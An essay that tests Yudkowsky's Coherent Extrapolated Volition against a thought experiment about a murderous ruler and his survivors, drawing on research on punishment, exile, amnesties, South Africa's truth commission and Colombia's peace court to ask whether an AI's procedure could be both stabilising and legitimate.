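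Most experiments on punishment let victims only punish or do nothing. In a 2014 experiment by Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues, one player divided some money unfairly, and the victim could compensate herself, punish him, or do both. Victims generally preferred to compensate themselves and leave the other player alone, even though punishing him would have cost them nothing. When people decided on behalf of someone else, they switched to the most punitive option.

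That reverses the earlier assumption about the hundred, that survivors wanted the ruler punished ten times as strongly as bystanders did. Some survivors might prefer a house and a pension, while bystanders might insist on a trial for the survivors' sake. The experiment shows that people may punish because nobody has offered them a better option. But it probably exaggerates how often one exists, since money can fully replace a few missing dollars but not a brother.

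### Meeting the offender

Yudkowsky's fourth condition, having grown up farther together, is the hardest to imitate. The closest imitation is a restorative justice conference, in which an offender who has admitted responsibility meets his victim, hears what he did to her and discusses how to make amends. A 2013 Campbell Collaboration review by Heather Strang, Lawrence Sherman and colleagues covered ten randomised trials of such conferences. Victims in the conference groups wanted revenge less and were more satisfied with how the authorities had handled their case than victims whose cases took the usual course.

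These trials involved real crimes and victims, so the evidence is much closer to the survivors' situation than a game played for dollars. However, they included only cases in which both sides were willing to meet, so they had no one comparable to a survivor who would never sit in a room with the ruler, or to a ruler who admits nothing. The conferences also often produced an apology, which makes it difficult to tell whether contact reduced the wish for revenge or whether the victims had received part of what they wanted.

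A trial in Sierra Leone came closer still, because the wrongs were war crimes and victims and perpetrators had to go on living near each other. A local organisation called Fambul Tok held village forums in which victims described what had happened to them and perpetrators confessed and asked for forgiveness. Jacobus Cilliers, Oeindrila Dube and Bilal Siddiqi randomised the programme across 200 villages and in 2016 reported results for 2,383 people. In the villages with forums, people forgave perpetrators more, had larger social networks and contributed more to public projects, but they also had more depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. The researchers found both the social benefits and the psychological harms after nine months in some villages and after 31 months in others.

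This is the strongest evidence that contact can lead victims to forgive serious wrongs, but it also shows that forgiving may harm them. If an AI modelled the survivors' next thirty years living beside the ruler and found that they had forgiven him, it would still need to know why. They might have come to understand him better, or they might have given way because the whole village was watching and expected it, which is Baum's worry about groupthink. The increase in depression makes it harder to treat forgiveness as a sign that extrapolation has done the victims good, though it doesn't prove that the forgiveness was insincere.

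### Which wishes would probably last

The evidence bears very unevenly on the five wishes that a victim might have.

| Wish | Would it probably last? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retributive preference | Yes, more than any other wish for suffering | People ask for prison when it protects nobody, and endorse desert as a reason |
| Acknowledgement or repair | Yes, but the wrongdoer could satisfy it | Victims value understanding and compensation |
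| Revenge | In part | It can disappoint, and it weakens among victims willing to meet the offender |
| Protection, as a reason to punish | No, if she is really safe | A superintelligence could protect her without a prison |
| Cruelty for its own sake | Unclear | Participants were nearly always responding to a wrong |

The retributive preference comes first mainly because it depends on so few factual beliefs that knowledge could correct. A survivor who wants revenge because she expects relief may be wrong about the relief, and one who wants prison for safety may be wrong about the danger. But one who thinks the ruler deserves prison has made no prediction that could turn out false. To give up her preference, she would have to change her mind about desert itself, and reading a few pages of argument against free will has not reliably made people do that. Most of this evidence comes from people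 judging strangers, however, so it is better evidence about the 60 bystanders than about the 30 survivors.

This persistence is worrying in fanatics. If ordinary students keep their beliefs about what wrongdoers deserve even when punishment serves no further purpose, the nine people in the ruler's camp who think that heretics deserve torment may keep theirs too.

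## What settlements with powerful wrongdoers show

If the wish to see wrongdoers punished is as durable as the experiments suggest, the ruler among the hundred has good reason to fear an AI that gives everyone a say. Real rulers have long had similar reason to fear courts and the people they oppressed. History supports the common assumptions that the prospect of punishment makes rulers fight on and that sparing them brings peace by sacrificing their victims' interests, though there are more exceptions than defenders of these assumptions usually admit.

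### Why a promise of safety is hard to believe

Suppose the other 99 people offer the ruler a quiet exile if he steps down. He can punish them for breaking their word while he has an army, but once he gives it up, nothing stops them from putting him on trial. Because he can foresee this, he may refuse an offer that both sides prefer to war. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

Suppose, as before, that he values his palace at 10, safe exile at 0 and prison at −10, and that if he fights, he either keeps the palace or goes to prison. The offer then beats fighting only if the promise is more than twice as likely to hold as he is to win. With a 30% chance of winning, for example, he has to be more than 60% sure of the promise. If his chance is 50% or higher, even a certain exile is no better than fighting. *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* presents a formal model of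 international conflict in which leaders similarly concede more when losing office would harm them less.

Exile used to solve much of the problem, because a ruler's enemies could not reach him abroad. Idi Amin, whose regime killed several hundred thousand Ugandans, lived comfortably in Saudi Arabia until his death. But a host country can break its promise too. Charles Taylor gave up the presidency of Liberia in 2003 for supposedly safe exile in Nigeria. Three years later, after George W. Bush had refused to meet Nigeria's president, Nigeria handed Taylor over, and a court sentenced him to fifty years in prison.

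Later rulers have asked for better guarantees. When Yahya Jammeh of Gambia lost an election and refused to leave, the United Nations, the African Union and the West African bloc ECOWAS jointly pledged to respect his "security and rights". Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch point out that he chose exile in Equatorial Guinea, a dictatorship that is not a member of the International Criminal Court. In December 2024 ECOWAS approved a special tribunal for crimes committed under his rule, and other dictators have probably noticed.

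### Exile after Pinochet

In 1998 British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile. It was the first time a foreign state had arrested a former leader for international human rights crimes. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Krcmaric 2018) compares rulers who presided over atrocities with rulers who didn't. The two groups used to go into exile at almost the same rate, but those who presided over atrocities are now about six times less likely to flee than the others.

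*The Price of Justice* (2014), an early draft by Krcmaric, shows how he tested this. He counted a leader as guilty if state agents had deliberately killed at least 1,000 civilians from one group during his rule. The ruler among the hundred would not count as guilty, although he killed a sixth of the population. The draft covers 5,257 years of individual leaders' rule from 1960 to 1997 and 2,224 from 1998 to 2010. Few leaders flee in any given year, so the estimate for the later period is very imprecise. On the draft's figures, guilt could have cut the odds of exile in that period by a factor of between about 1.5 and more than 40.

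The comparison might also mislead if rulers who still commit atrocities after 1998 are unusually reckless, since reckless rulers might refuse exile anyway. Krcmaric modelled the decisions to commit atrocities and to flee together, and found no sign of this bias. He also found no gap in exile rates between guilty and innocent rulers from 1989 to 1997, so the end of the Cold War probably doesn't explain the later gap.

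The evidence that wars last longer is weaker. In the draft, a civil war after 1998 was about half as likely to end at any given moment if a guilty leader was in power. Before 1998, such a war was about a fifth less likely to end, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two periods could also be due to chance, so the draft doesn't firmly establish that fear of prosecution made wars longer.

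Muammar Gaddafi of Libya turned down several offers of sanctuary in 2011 and fought until he was killed. Krcmaric's other main example, Bashar al-Assad of Syria, fled to Moscow in December 2024, but only when rebels were entering his capital after thirteen years of war. Exile in Russia, which doesn't belong to the ICC, was still possible for him, but it did nothing to shorten the war.

Prosecution may also prevent crimes. Krcmaric (2018), in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, argues that rulers have a reason not to commit atrocities if doing so would deprive them of a comfortable retirement. Prosecution comes too late to deter the ruler who has already killed 20 people, but it may deter a neighbouring ruler who is watching what happens to him. *I'll Be Back?* argues that exiled leaders can stir up conflict at home, so exile can also harm the people left behind.

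### An opposition with something to hide

The commitment problem should be smaller if the opposition would also suffer from breaking the deal. Nalepa and Powell (2016), in *The Role of Domestic Opposition and International Justice Regimes in Peaceful Transitions*, looked for this effect in data on autocracies from 1998 to 2007. An opposition that has committed atrocities itself has a reason to keep an amnesty, because its own leaders could be prosecuted if the amnesty ended. A strong ICC undermines this arrangement because both sides face the threat of prosecution whatever they promise each other.

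Chicago Policy Review's *Intermestic Dynamics of Power Transitions in Dictatorships* summarises the estimates, which treat the court as stronger where a country and its neighbours had ratified its founding treaty. Where the court was weak, a guilty dictator's predicted chance of leaving rose from about 50% to over 90% as civilian deaths caused by the opposition rose from none to 12,623. Where the court was strong, his chance was only slightly above zero, however many civilians the opposition had killed.

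These are predictions from a model, and the extreme ones depend on few cases. Governments also choose whether to ratify, so dictatorships under a strong court may differ in other ways from those under a weak one. Still, the finding suggests a problem for the 30 survivors. They have killed nobody, so they have nothing to lose from a trial, and the ruler would trust their promise less than a rival gang's.

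### Do amnesties keep the peace?

Mallinder (2018) reports that over 49% of comprehensive peace agreements since 1990 provided for an amnesty, and that governments carried out 83% of these commitments. She finds a consensus in the comparative literature that amnesties in negotiated settlements tend to help peace last.

The political scientist Geoff Dancy is more sceptical about amnesties for atrocities, the kind that matters most here. In *The Impact of Amnesties on Violence and Peace*, he studied 297 amnesty laws aimed at ending civil wars and found that only 77 of them, or 26%, explicitly protected people who had committed serious human rights violations. Most amnesties forgave people for taking up arms. Governments passed 60% of the amnesties during the fighting, and these were associated with longer wars, perhaps because rebels saw them as a trick or a sign of weakness. Amnesties passed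 after the fighting ended made a return to war less likely, unless they covered atrocities.

Such comparisons are difficult mainly because governments don't grant amnesties at random. Suppose that without amnesties, war would return in 6 of 10 dangerous countries and 2 of 10 calm ones. If all the dangerous countries and none of the calm ones granted amnesties, and this prevented one war, war would return in 5 of the 10 countries with an amnesty and 2 of the 10 without. Amnesties would look harmful even though they had prevented a war. Trials can look more helpful than they are, because governments can more easily try generals who have already lost power, and those countries might have been peaceful anyway.

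Dancy's article *Deals with the Devil?* (2018) uses models meant to correct for this and still finds no observable pacifying effect from amnesties for serious violations. It covers only 77 such laws, so it could have missed a modest effect. An average effect is also weak evidence about the single case in which a general really would have bombed the capital.

*Behind Bars and Bargains* (Dancy, Marchesi and colleagues, 2019) studied new democracies and also tried to account for selection. Prosecutions were associated with less torture, unlawful killing, disappearance and political imprisonment. Amnesties were associated with better civil and political rights, such as free speech and free elections. A country can do both by trying some people and giving others amnesty, which is roughly what South Africa and Colombia set out to do.

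### South Africa: amnesty for the truth

South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 promised amnesty for political crimes committed under apartheid. Desmond Tutu, the archbishop who chaired the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, later argued that the security forces would have wrecked the settlement without an amnesty. Parliament attached conditions to it. Each person had to apply individually, disclose everything relevant and show that he had acted for a political purpose. He did not have to apologise. If he succeeded, his victims could not sue him or have him prosecuted.

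The family of Steve Biko, the activist who died after police beat him in 1977, joined other families in challenging the amnesty law. The Constitutional Court upheld it in 1996. It reasoned that without amnesty, killers would have no incentive to tell the truth, and the country might never have reached democracy peacefully.

About 7,100 people applied for amnesty. The commission's best-known tally is 849 grants and 5,392 refusals, so roughly one application in eight succeeded. Some later counts put the successes at over 1,100, or about one in six. Most unsuccessful applicants were prisoners whose crimes had no political purpose, so the low success rate is weak evidence of how strict the commission was with torturers. Only around 300 applicants came from the old government's security forces. The offer of amnesty worked best on people who otherwise expected to be punished. More policemen came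 forward after a court convicted Eugene de Kock, who had run a police death squad, but soldiers had less reason to apply once a court had acquitted the former defence minister Magnus Malan.

Opinions of the exchange depended on what victims got from it. In 2000 and 2001, the political scientist James Gibson surveyed more than 3,700 South Africans and gave them different versions of a story about a man who received amnesty for a killing. Respondents thought the amnesty less unfair if the victim's family had been able to speak, had received a sincere apology or had been compensated. None of these required the killer to suffer, which fits the laboratory evidence that victims often want acknowledgement or repair. However, most of the respondents were judging a stranger's case.

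Surveys of victims are less encouraging. Debra Kaminer and colleagues (2001) compared 134 survivors who had testified to the commission publicly, privately or not at all. The three groups did not differ significantly in forgiveness or mental health. David Backer interviewed victims around Cape Town in 2002 and 2003, and many of them again in 2008. By then they had become much less willing to accept the amnesties.

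They had reason to change their minds, because the state had not kept its side of the bargain. The commission had recommended payments of roughly 17,000 to 23,000 rand a year for six years, but the government made a single payment of 30,000 rand, less than a third of the lowest recommended total. The commission passed about 300 cases to prosecutors, and hardly any came to trial. It refused amnesty to the policemen who had interrogated Biko, but no court tried them. In 2025 President Cyril Ramaphosa set up an inquiry into whether earlier governments had blocked such prosecutions.

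So the victims faced a commitment problem as well. The killers received amnesty at once, while the victims had to wait for compensation and for trials of those who hadn't confessed. Once the dangerous men were safe from prosecution and the election was over, the victims had little power to make anyone provide either.

### Colombia: who voted for peace

In 2016 the Colombian government signed a peace deal with the FARC, a guerrilla army it had fought for half a century. The deal guaranteed the FARC's new political party ten seats in Congress for two terms and let guerrillas who confessed to their crimes avoid prison. Voters rejected it on 2 October by 50.2% to 49.8%, a margin of about 54,000 votes out of nearly 13 million. Fewer than 38% of eligible voters took part.

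Many of the places that had suffered most voted Yes. In Bojayá, where a FARC mortar hit a church full of sheltering villagers in 2002 and killed at least 79 people, 96% voted Yes. By a widely reported count, Yes won in 67 of the 81 municipalities hit hardest by the war. But in the departments of Antioquia and Meta, which had also seen terrible violence, more than 60% voted No.

The vote doesn't show that suffering had made people merciful. The No vote closely followed support for Álvaro Uribe, the former president who led the campaign against the deal, and he had less support in much of the poor periphery. The deal also promised land reform and investment to these regions. Above all, the people of Bojayá lived where the fighting would resume if the deal failed, so someone there could have voted Yes while still wanting every commander in prison.

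Victims also don't necessarily differ much from everyone else. In a nationwide survey published in 2015, Enzo Nussio, Angelika Rettberg and Juan Ugarriza found that Colombian victims and non-victims held broadly similar views on how to deal with the crimes of the war. This is another reason to doubt the earlier assumption that survivors want punishment ten times as strongly as bystanders.

### The peace court's sentences

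The government renegotiated the deal within weeks and had Congress approve it without another referendum. The agreement created the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a court that judges both guerrillas and soldiers. It can grant amnesty for rebellion but not for war crimes or crimes against humanity. The penalty for those crimes depends heavily on when the accused tells the truth.

| What the accused does | Sanction |
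|---|---|
| Admits full responsibility early | 5 to 8 years of reparative work and restricted liberty, without prison |
| Admits it late, before judgment | 5 to 8 years in prison |
| Denies it and loses | 15 to 20 years in prison |

On 16 September 2025 the court passed its first sentence, giving seven former FARC leaders the maximum of eight years' reparative work for a policy of kidnapping with more than 21,000 victims. Their tasks include helping to clear landmines and search for the missing. Two days later it sentenced twelve former soldiers, also without prison time, for their part in 135 murders of civilians whom the army had passed off as guerrillas killed in combat.

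Victims disagreed about the result. Ingrid Betancourt, a former presidential candidate whom the FARC held captive for more than six years, and others condemned the guerrillas' sentence as too lenient. Some victims had valued the 2022 hearings, where former commanders listened to the people they had kidnapped and admitted what they had done. As with restorative justice conferences, it is hard to tell whether satisfied victims no longer wanted prison or had accepted the best outcome available. The sentence came almost nine years after the deal, and some victims died before it was issued.

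The fighters also had trouble trusting the promises made to them. In 2018 Colombian police arrested a FARC negotiator known as Jesús Santrich because the United States wanted him extradited on drug charges. The FARC's chief negotiator, Iván Márquez, went into hiding and announced in 2019 that he was taking up arms again, accusing the state of betrayal. Drug money may have mattered to him as well. But more than 400 former fighters have been murdered since the deal, so it was reasonable for a guerrilla to worry about giving up his rifle.

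### What would change with an AI

None of these people were deciding under anything like Yudkowsky's four conditions. They were often frightened and badly informed, and they were bargaining with armed people. A vote for the Colombian deal, like Fred's request for box A, is a decision that may differ from the volition behind it. The South African interviews come closer to those conditions, because by 2008 the victims had lived with the bargain for years and no longer feared a civil war if it failed. They liked it less than before, which fits the idea that fear had made them seem more forgiving than they were, although the broken promises alone could explain the change.

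A superintelligence that could enforce any promise would remove the commitment problem for both sides. The ruler could be certain of staying safe in exile, and the survivors could be certain of getting their compensation and a full account of what happened to the dead. But the ruler would have to believe this before the AI existed, so he would have to trust its builders to build what they had described. He has no more reason to trust them than Taylor had to trust Nigeria.

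Removing the problem would also weaken the usual justification for amnesty. The Constitutional Court accepted a loss of justice because it saw no other way to get the truth and a peaceful transition. An AI that was already running could presumably find the graves without a confession and disarm the ruler without a war. The survivors would then gain nothing from leaving him unpunished, and anyone who still favoured it would need another reason, such as mercy or the belief that nobody deserves to suffer.

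If the builders had needed his computers or his silence, they might already have promised him the house. The AI would then enforce that promise against 30 people who never agreed to it.

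## Whether one procedure can be both stabilising and legitimate

CEV should make private promises of that kind unnecessary, because Yudkowsky meant it to give nobody alive today a motive to fight over the starting point. He argued in 2004 that the code would contain very little worth fighting over, since it would not mention Democrats or Republicans, or settle whether Germany or France gets Alsace-Lorraine. The builders would be choosing mathematical definitions and training methods, and could hardly tell which citizens would gain from them. He also offered to pick the program's random numbers with thirteen dice if anyone suspected that those numbers would decide who rules Australia.

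He also suggests that as long as careful projects don't know whether they have anything to fight over, they can agree not to care. But the ruler among the hundred knows that he killed 20 people and that most of the others would like to see him punished, even if he can't predict everything that humanity would want after reflection.

### Agreeing on the question before the answer

Arbital explains the hope with an example of two honest scientists. Millikan believes an electron weighs 9.1 × 10^−28 grams, and Nannikan believes it weighs a million times less. Each would object to an AI programmed with the other's figure, and neither would be happy with a figure in between. But they could agree to give the AI the rules of probability and a preference for simple theories, and let it work out the mass. They would then agree on the question while expecting different answers. Arbital adds that agreement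 is easier if the AI hasn't produced an answer yet, or never tells them what it was.

In the moral version, Alice and Bob expect their extrapolated volitions to differ, and Alice would like the AI to follow hers. She needs the support of Carol, Dennis and Evelyn, who have no reason to prefer her volition to Bob's unless they think it is closer to their own. If they care about their own volitions, they would do better to ask for votes themselves, so everyone gets an equal vote. Arbital calls this a Schelling point, an option people can settle on without much negotiation because it stands out.

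The argument works as long as Alice has to persuade people. A ruler with an army only needs to frighten Carol and Dennis, which is easier than persuading them.

Both scientists want the AI to work out the answer partly because neither knows it. If Nannikan had secretly weighed an electron and found that Millikan was right, he would no longer want the AI to work it out. The ruler says that the 20 people he killed were plotting against him. If he believes this, he might welcome an AI that could establish the facts, but if he invented the plot, he already knows what it would find. Unlike the scientists, he could also go to prison if the AI showed that he was wrong.

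### Equal votes or votes by influence

Equal votes would reduce the influence of everyone who now has more than an equal share, which is why the unnamed commenter on Arbital thought they would cause conflict. To see how his alternative would affect the hundred, suppose that the ruler holds 40% of all influence, through money, soldiers and control over the project, and that the rest is divided as follows.

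| | People | Equal votes | Votes by present influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler | 1 | 1% | 40% |
| His enforcers | 9 | 9% | 18% |
| Survivors | 30 | 30% | 3% |
| Bystanders | 60 | 60% | 39% |

A simple model gives each person a share of the future equal to their share of the votes. If the ruler values the future in proportion to how much of it he controls, equal votes are worth 1% of the whole future to him. Trying to seize the AI would get him everything if he won and nothing if he lost, so he should try if his chance of winning is above 1%. If votes were weighted by influence, he should try only if his chance was above 40%. For stability alone, each person's share of the votes should therefore equal their chance of winning a fight, which their present influence roughly indicates.

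A less ambitious ruler, who mainly wants a palace, good dinners and a long life, might be no trouble. A hundredth of what a superintelligence could build would give him nearly all of that, so he would be foolish to gamble for more. The commenter accepts that growth can settle conflicts among people who just want to live happy, normal lives. But many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and these wishes compete however much wealth there is. More wealth won't satisfy a ruler who wants to command real people, or a survivor who wants every torturer punished.

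Weighting votes by influence would be very hard to justify to the survivors. Each of them would have 0.1% of the votes, and the man who tortured them would have 400 times as many. If all 120 people had equal influence before he took power, his share was 0.8%, so he seized nearly all of his present 40%. Equal votes would also reward him slightly for the murders, by raising his share to 1%, but weighting by influence would give him 48 times his original share.

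Weighting people by influence might also move the fight to an earlier date. If the builders announced that they would measure everyone's influence on 1 January, a ruler could gain votes by recruiting soldiers in December. The builders could use a past date instead, but then the weights would no longer match people's present ability to wreck the project, which was the reason for using influence.

The commenter imagines becoming dictator of the world tomorrow and wanting not to be a jerk about it. He could divide everything equally among living people or leave it where it is. He doesn't claim that existing influence is just, and he thinks people would justifiably object to either choice. Among the hundred, a bystander who built her own house has a fair complaint against equal shares, while the ruler, whose power comes from robbery, has hardly any. But to separate honest influence from stolen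 influence, someone would have to establish who stole what, which is much like the trial the ruler wants to avoid.

### Who controls the project

The builders can choose between these weightings only if they keep control of the project. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, doubted that they would. His *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) accused Yudkowsky of ignoring the politics that would come before a superintelligence. (SIAI was the Singularity Institute, now MIRI.) Hibbard read the 2004 text as advising people to ignore the politics of AI design because good and evil designers were equally likely to build a dangerous AI. In his view, the institute would then have to finish before Google, IBM and the US Department of Defense. Even if it did, he expected the government to take over the project and threaten the staff with prison if they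 continued or published their work.

His precedent is George Davida, a professor who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977 and, by Hibbard's account, received this treatment. Hibbard adds that researchers later published a great deal of work on cryptography and the government largely gave up trying to suppress it. This weakens the precedent a little, but a government or ruler would need to seize a superintelligence only once.

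Yudkowsky had a decent reason for setting politics aside in 2004. There is little point in arguing over whose values to give an AI if nobody knows how to give it any. That reason weakens as the technical problem nears a solution. Arbital later says that rivals could set up commitment mechanisms or checks and balances in advance, so that whoever ends up with the AI still works on CEV. It doesn't specify these, and designing them is the kind of political work that Hibbard thought was missing.

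The ruler could praise equal votes for years and still send soldiers against the project the night before its launch. The builders would need guards, foreign allies or bystanders willing to resist him, and bystanders are more likely to take that risk for a project they consider fair. Legitimacy can therefore make a project more stable. A secret promise to let the ruler keep his palace might secure his cooperation, but if it leaked, the builders might lose everyone else's.

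Hibbard also asked what would happen if people's extrapolated volitions didn't converge and the AI declined to act. Yudkowsky regards this as a safe failure. But an AI that declined to act wouldn't stop anyone else from building a superintelligence by other means, and the ruler could have his own team ready to do so.

### "Your wiser self would forgive him"

Suppose the builders keep control, and the AI finds that the hundred, once extrapolated, would not punish the ruler. A survivor asks why, and somebody tells her that her wiser self would forgive him.

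Yudkowsky gives her a reason to be suspicious, since he would not believe a "politician who claims to follow Fred's volition when Fred himself protests." He had human guesswork and meddling in mind, so suppose the AI is free of both and its prediction about her is perfectly accurate.

The survivor still hasn't agreed to anything, and Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. We do sometimes act on what a person would say. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would presumably consent, but not if the patient wakes up first and refuses. The survivor is like the patient who has woken up, because she can answer for herself and is refusing.

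The prediction could still be useful as a sign that there is something she doesn't know. If her wiser self forgives the ruler because his brother gave the orders, the AI can show her the evidence. If an argument changed her wiser self's mind, the AI can give her that argument. She might then forgive him, and the decision would be her own. If neither works, and she would forgive him only after becoming a different sort of person, the prediction describes someone she may not want to become.

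Yudkowsky guesses that a CEV would hurt people if it argued with them or displayed its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. He wants one that will "shut up and help." He also writes that "A CEV has no moral authority" and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it. The AI's silence would spare the survivor a lecture about her anger, but she would have to live with an unexplained decision by a machine that, according to Yudkowsky, has no moral authority.

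His best answer is that the arrangement need not last. He expects CEV to give way to direct voting as people become wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. The survivor might then vote for a trial. This is reassuring if the ruler is still alive and the evidence still exists, but less so if he has already died.

The AI could also ask her now. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, hold that people reveal their will only through deliberate, voluntary acts, such as votes whose effects everyone understands. They calculate that if everyone on Earth wrote one statement about the future and judged everyone's statements at ten seconds each, a year of non-stop work would cover 0.04% of the judgements. An AI that serves billions of people will therefore have to guess most of what they want. But the hundred could judge each other's statements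 in about 17 minutes, and each survivor could say in ten seconds whether the ruler may go unpunished. The AI would have to protect the survivors from him first, since an answer given in fear would not be voluntary.

CEV could easily end up treating the ruler and the survivors of his torture differently. To avoid a fight before the launch, the builders need the agreement of the ruler as he is now, because his present self, not his wiser one, commands the soldiers. The survivors can't stop the project, so the builders can predict what they would accept instead of negotiating with them.

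### A truce and a settlement

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls discusses Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. They might tolerate each other while neither could win, but either side would have stopped doing so if it had become strong enough. Rawls calls such an arrangement a modus vivendi, essentially a truce. He contrasts it with toleration that each side supports for its own moral reasons and would keep supporting if it became the stronger side. He later called this "stability for the right reasons".

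If the survivors let the ruler keep his palace because he could burn down the capital if they refused, they have made a truce. Truces usually break down when the balance of power changes, but a superintelligence could enforce this one for ever.

If an AI permanently enforced a tyrant's terms, it would make things worse for the survivors. People who accept a bad truce can usually hope for better terms once the tyrant weakens. Chilean judges, for example, began to pursue Pinochet after he had given up command of the army. Under permanent enforcement the survivors would have no such hope, so it would matter much more whether they could accept the terms for moral reasons at the start.

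People obey rules they dislike for many reasons. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) mentions a litigant who accepts a judge's ruling against him because he considers the process valid, powerful people who uphold a system because they benefit from it, and coercion, as when the US government enforced desegregation after the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*. In that case the state used force on behalf of the people who had been wronged, and segregationists' resistance did not make the decision illegitimate.

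Rawls similarly doesn't let people veto fair terms if they refuse to offer fair terms to others, and he thinks a just society has to restrain them. On this view, the ruler's refusal to face a court affects how hard it will be to hold a trial, but not whether the trial would be wrong. A procedure could then be both legitimate and stabilising if the survivors and bystanders could accept it for moral reasons and somebody could restrain the ruler. The same standard limits what the survivors can demand. A survivor who wants a fair trial is proposing a rule she could accept if she were the accused, but one who wants endless torment probably isn't.

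### A floor that no vote can remove

Survivors would have less reason to fear a procedure that could never authorise torturing them again. *Position*, which argues against aligning AI with people's aggregated preferences, proposes constraints that no preference could override, even an extrapolated one. The AI would aim to be competent, but it would have to stay factually accurate, honest and lawful, even when violating one of these constraints would produce a better result.

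The honesty constraint would help the survivors. In the earlier story of the harmless rapist on his island, a fake prison film satisfied the public. An AI bound by this constraint could not help make such a film. It also could not tell a survivor that the ruler was sorry when he wasn't, even if her wiser self would have preferred the lie. Lawfulness means that predictable rules bind officials as well as citizens, so the AI could not help the ruler escape a legitimate court.

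But the floor isn't a list of rights, and it doesn't settle what anyone deserves. A properly enacted amnesty would satisfy it. On its own, the floor might permit torture under a clear law that applied to everyone, though the paper says that separate limits on lawful but harmful requests would still apply.

The paper also answers the charge that its floor is just one culture's values by arguing that each item can be checked against something other than people's preferences. For example, we can compare a claim with the facts, or an expression of confidence with the AI's own probabilities. This is a good defence of accuracy, but a right not to be tortured has no comparable check, so the protection that survivors need most would have to rest on an openly moral commitment.

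Yudkowsky's fear of getting some rights wrong seems a better argument for a short list than for no list, since he could include only the right he was surest of. He also says that he would decline to help people do some things even if they coherently wanted them, and that a CEV could properly decline too.

A right would also protect victims without making them bargain for it. Arbital expects people who think that justice requires protecting animals to use some of their bargaining strength to get that protection, because others may not agree that it is just. By the same reasoning, torture survivors would have to use part of their influence to avoid being tortured again, while a bystander could use all of hers to get a larger garden. Arbital's defence is that the programmers have no particular reason to listen to one side over the other. That is reasonable in a dispute about animals, but hard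 to justify to a woman who wants protection from the man who tortured her.

The same right could make the ruler less dangerous. As before, he values his palace at 10, safe exile at 0 and prison at −10. If he fights, he has a 30% chance of keeping the palace and otherwise goes to prison, so fighting is worth −4 to him. Suppose giving up would probably mean exile but carries a 1% chance of endless torment, which he values at −10,000. Giving up is then worth −100, so he fights. If the right rules out torment and the 1% chance is of prison instead, giving up is worth −0.1, so he doesn't fight.

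This doesn't help if the survivors insist on a trial. With exile as the alternative to conviction, he would accept a trial only if his chance of conviction was below 40%, and a fair court would almost certainly convict him.

### Leaving the question to people

Another answer is to stop looking for something that everyone's better self would endorse. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that societies function despite deep and lasting disagreements among their members, and that courts, legislatures and shared norms keep those disagreements under control. In the 2025 paper, Leibo and colleagues reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that unbiased people with enough time and information would eventually agree. They compare it to Euclid's parallel axiom, which geometers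 can replace and still have a consistent geometry.

The 2024 paper is a little unfair to CEV. In its account of Yudkowsky's story about al-Qaeda programmers, the programmers and an atheist discover that they share a single coherent extrapolated volition. In the original, they agree only on the procedure, and Yudkowsky doesn't assume that humanity wants anything coherent. But the paper's criticism does matter to the survivors. If people still disagree about punishment after extrapolation, an AI that acts only on agreement will do nothing about it, and the ruler will get what he wants.

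Leibo and colleagues point out that every decision about a shared AI produces winners and losers, and that a society has to keep the losers engaged. Ordinary institutions have an advantage in this because a survivor who is unhappy with a verdict can appeal, campaign to change the law or criticise the judge in the press. If an extrapolation has already taken her best arguments into account, she can do much less to contest the result.

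A society can manage conflict well and still be terrible. The 2025 paper acknowledges that people once considered slavery appropriate, and the ruler could say that his country was very orderly. The paper's best reply is that peaceful coexistence often relies on widely shared condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes. It defends this condemnation as a practical principle rather than a timeless truth, a difference that a survivor might not mind as long as the court convicts the ruler.

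One could therefore build a superintelligence with a narrower job. It would disarm the ruler, protect everyone (including him) and preserve the evidence. Human courts would decide on punishment and would have to give reasons for their verdicts. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want CEV to give civilisation emergency first aid without doing humanity's work for it. The AI would no longer have to decide whether a survivor's anger was malice or a judgement about justice, and the ruler would lose the veto over his own punishment that the consent rule gives him.

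Human courts also convict innocent people, and an AI that could read minds would know when this happened. If it stayed silent, it would let innocent people go to prison. If it told the court everything it knew, the judges might have little left to decide except the sentence.

Somebody would also have to choose the judges. The ruler presumably appointed the present ones, so leaving them in place would favour him. If the bystanders elected new ones, those who had moved into the victims' houses would have a vote. The AI could at least guarantee that an independent court sat and that somebody carried out its sentence, which would have helped the South African victims who waited for trials that rarely came. But the ruler would know about this guarantee before the launch, while he still had an army he could use to resist.
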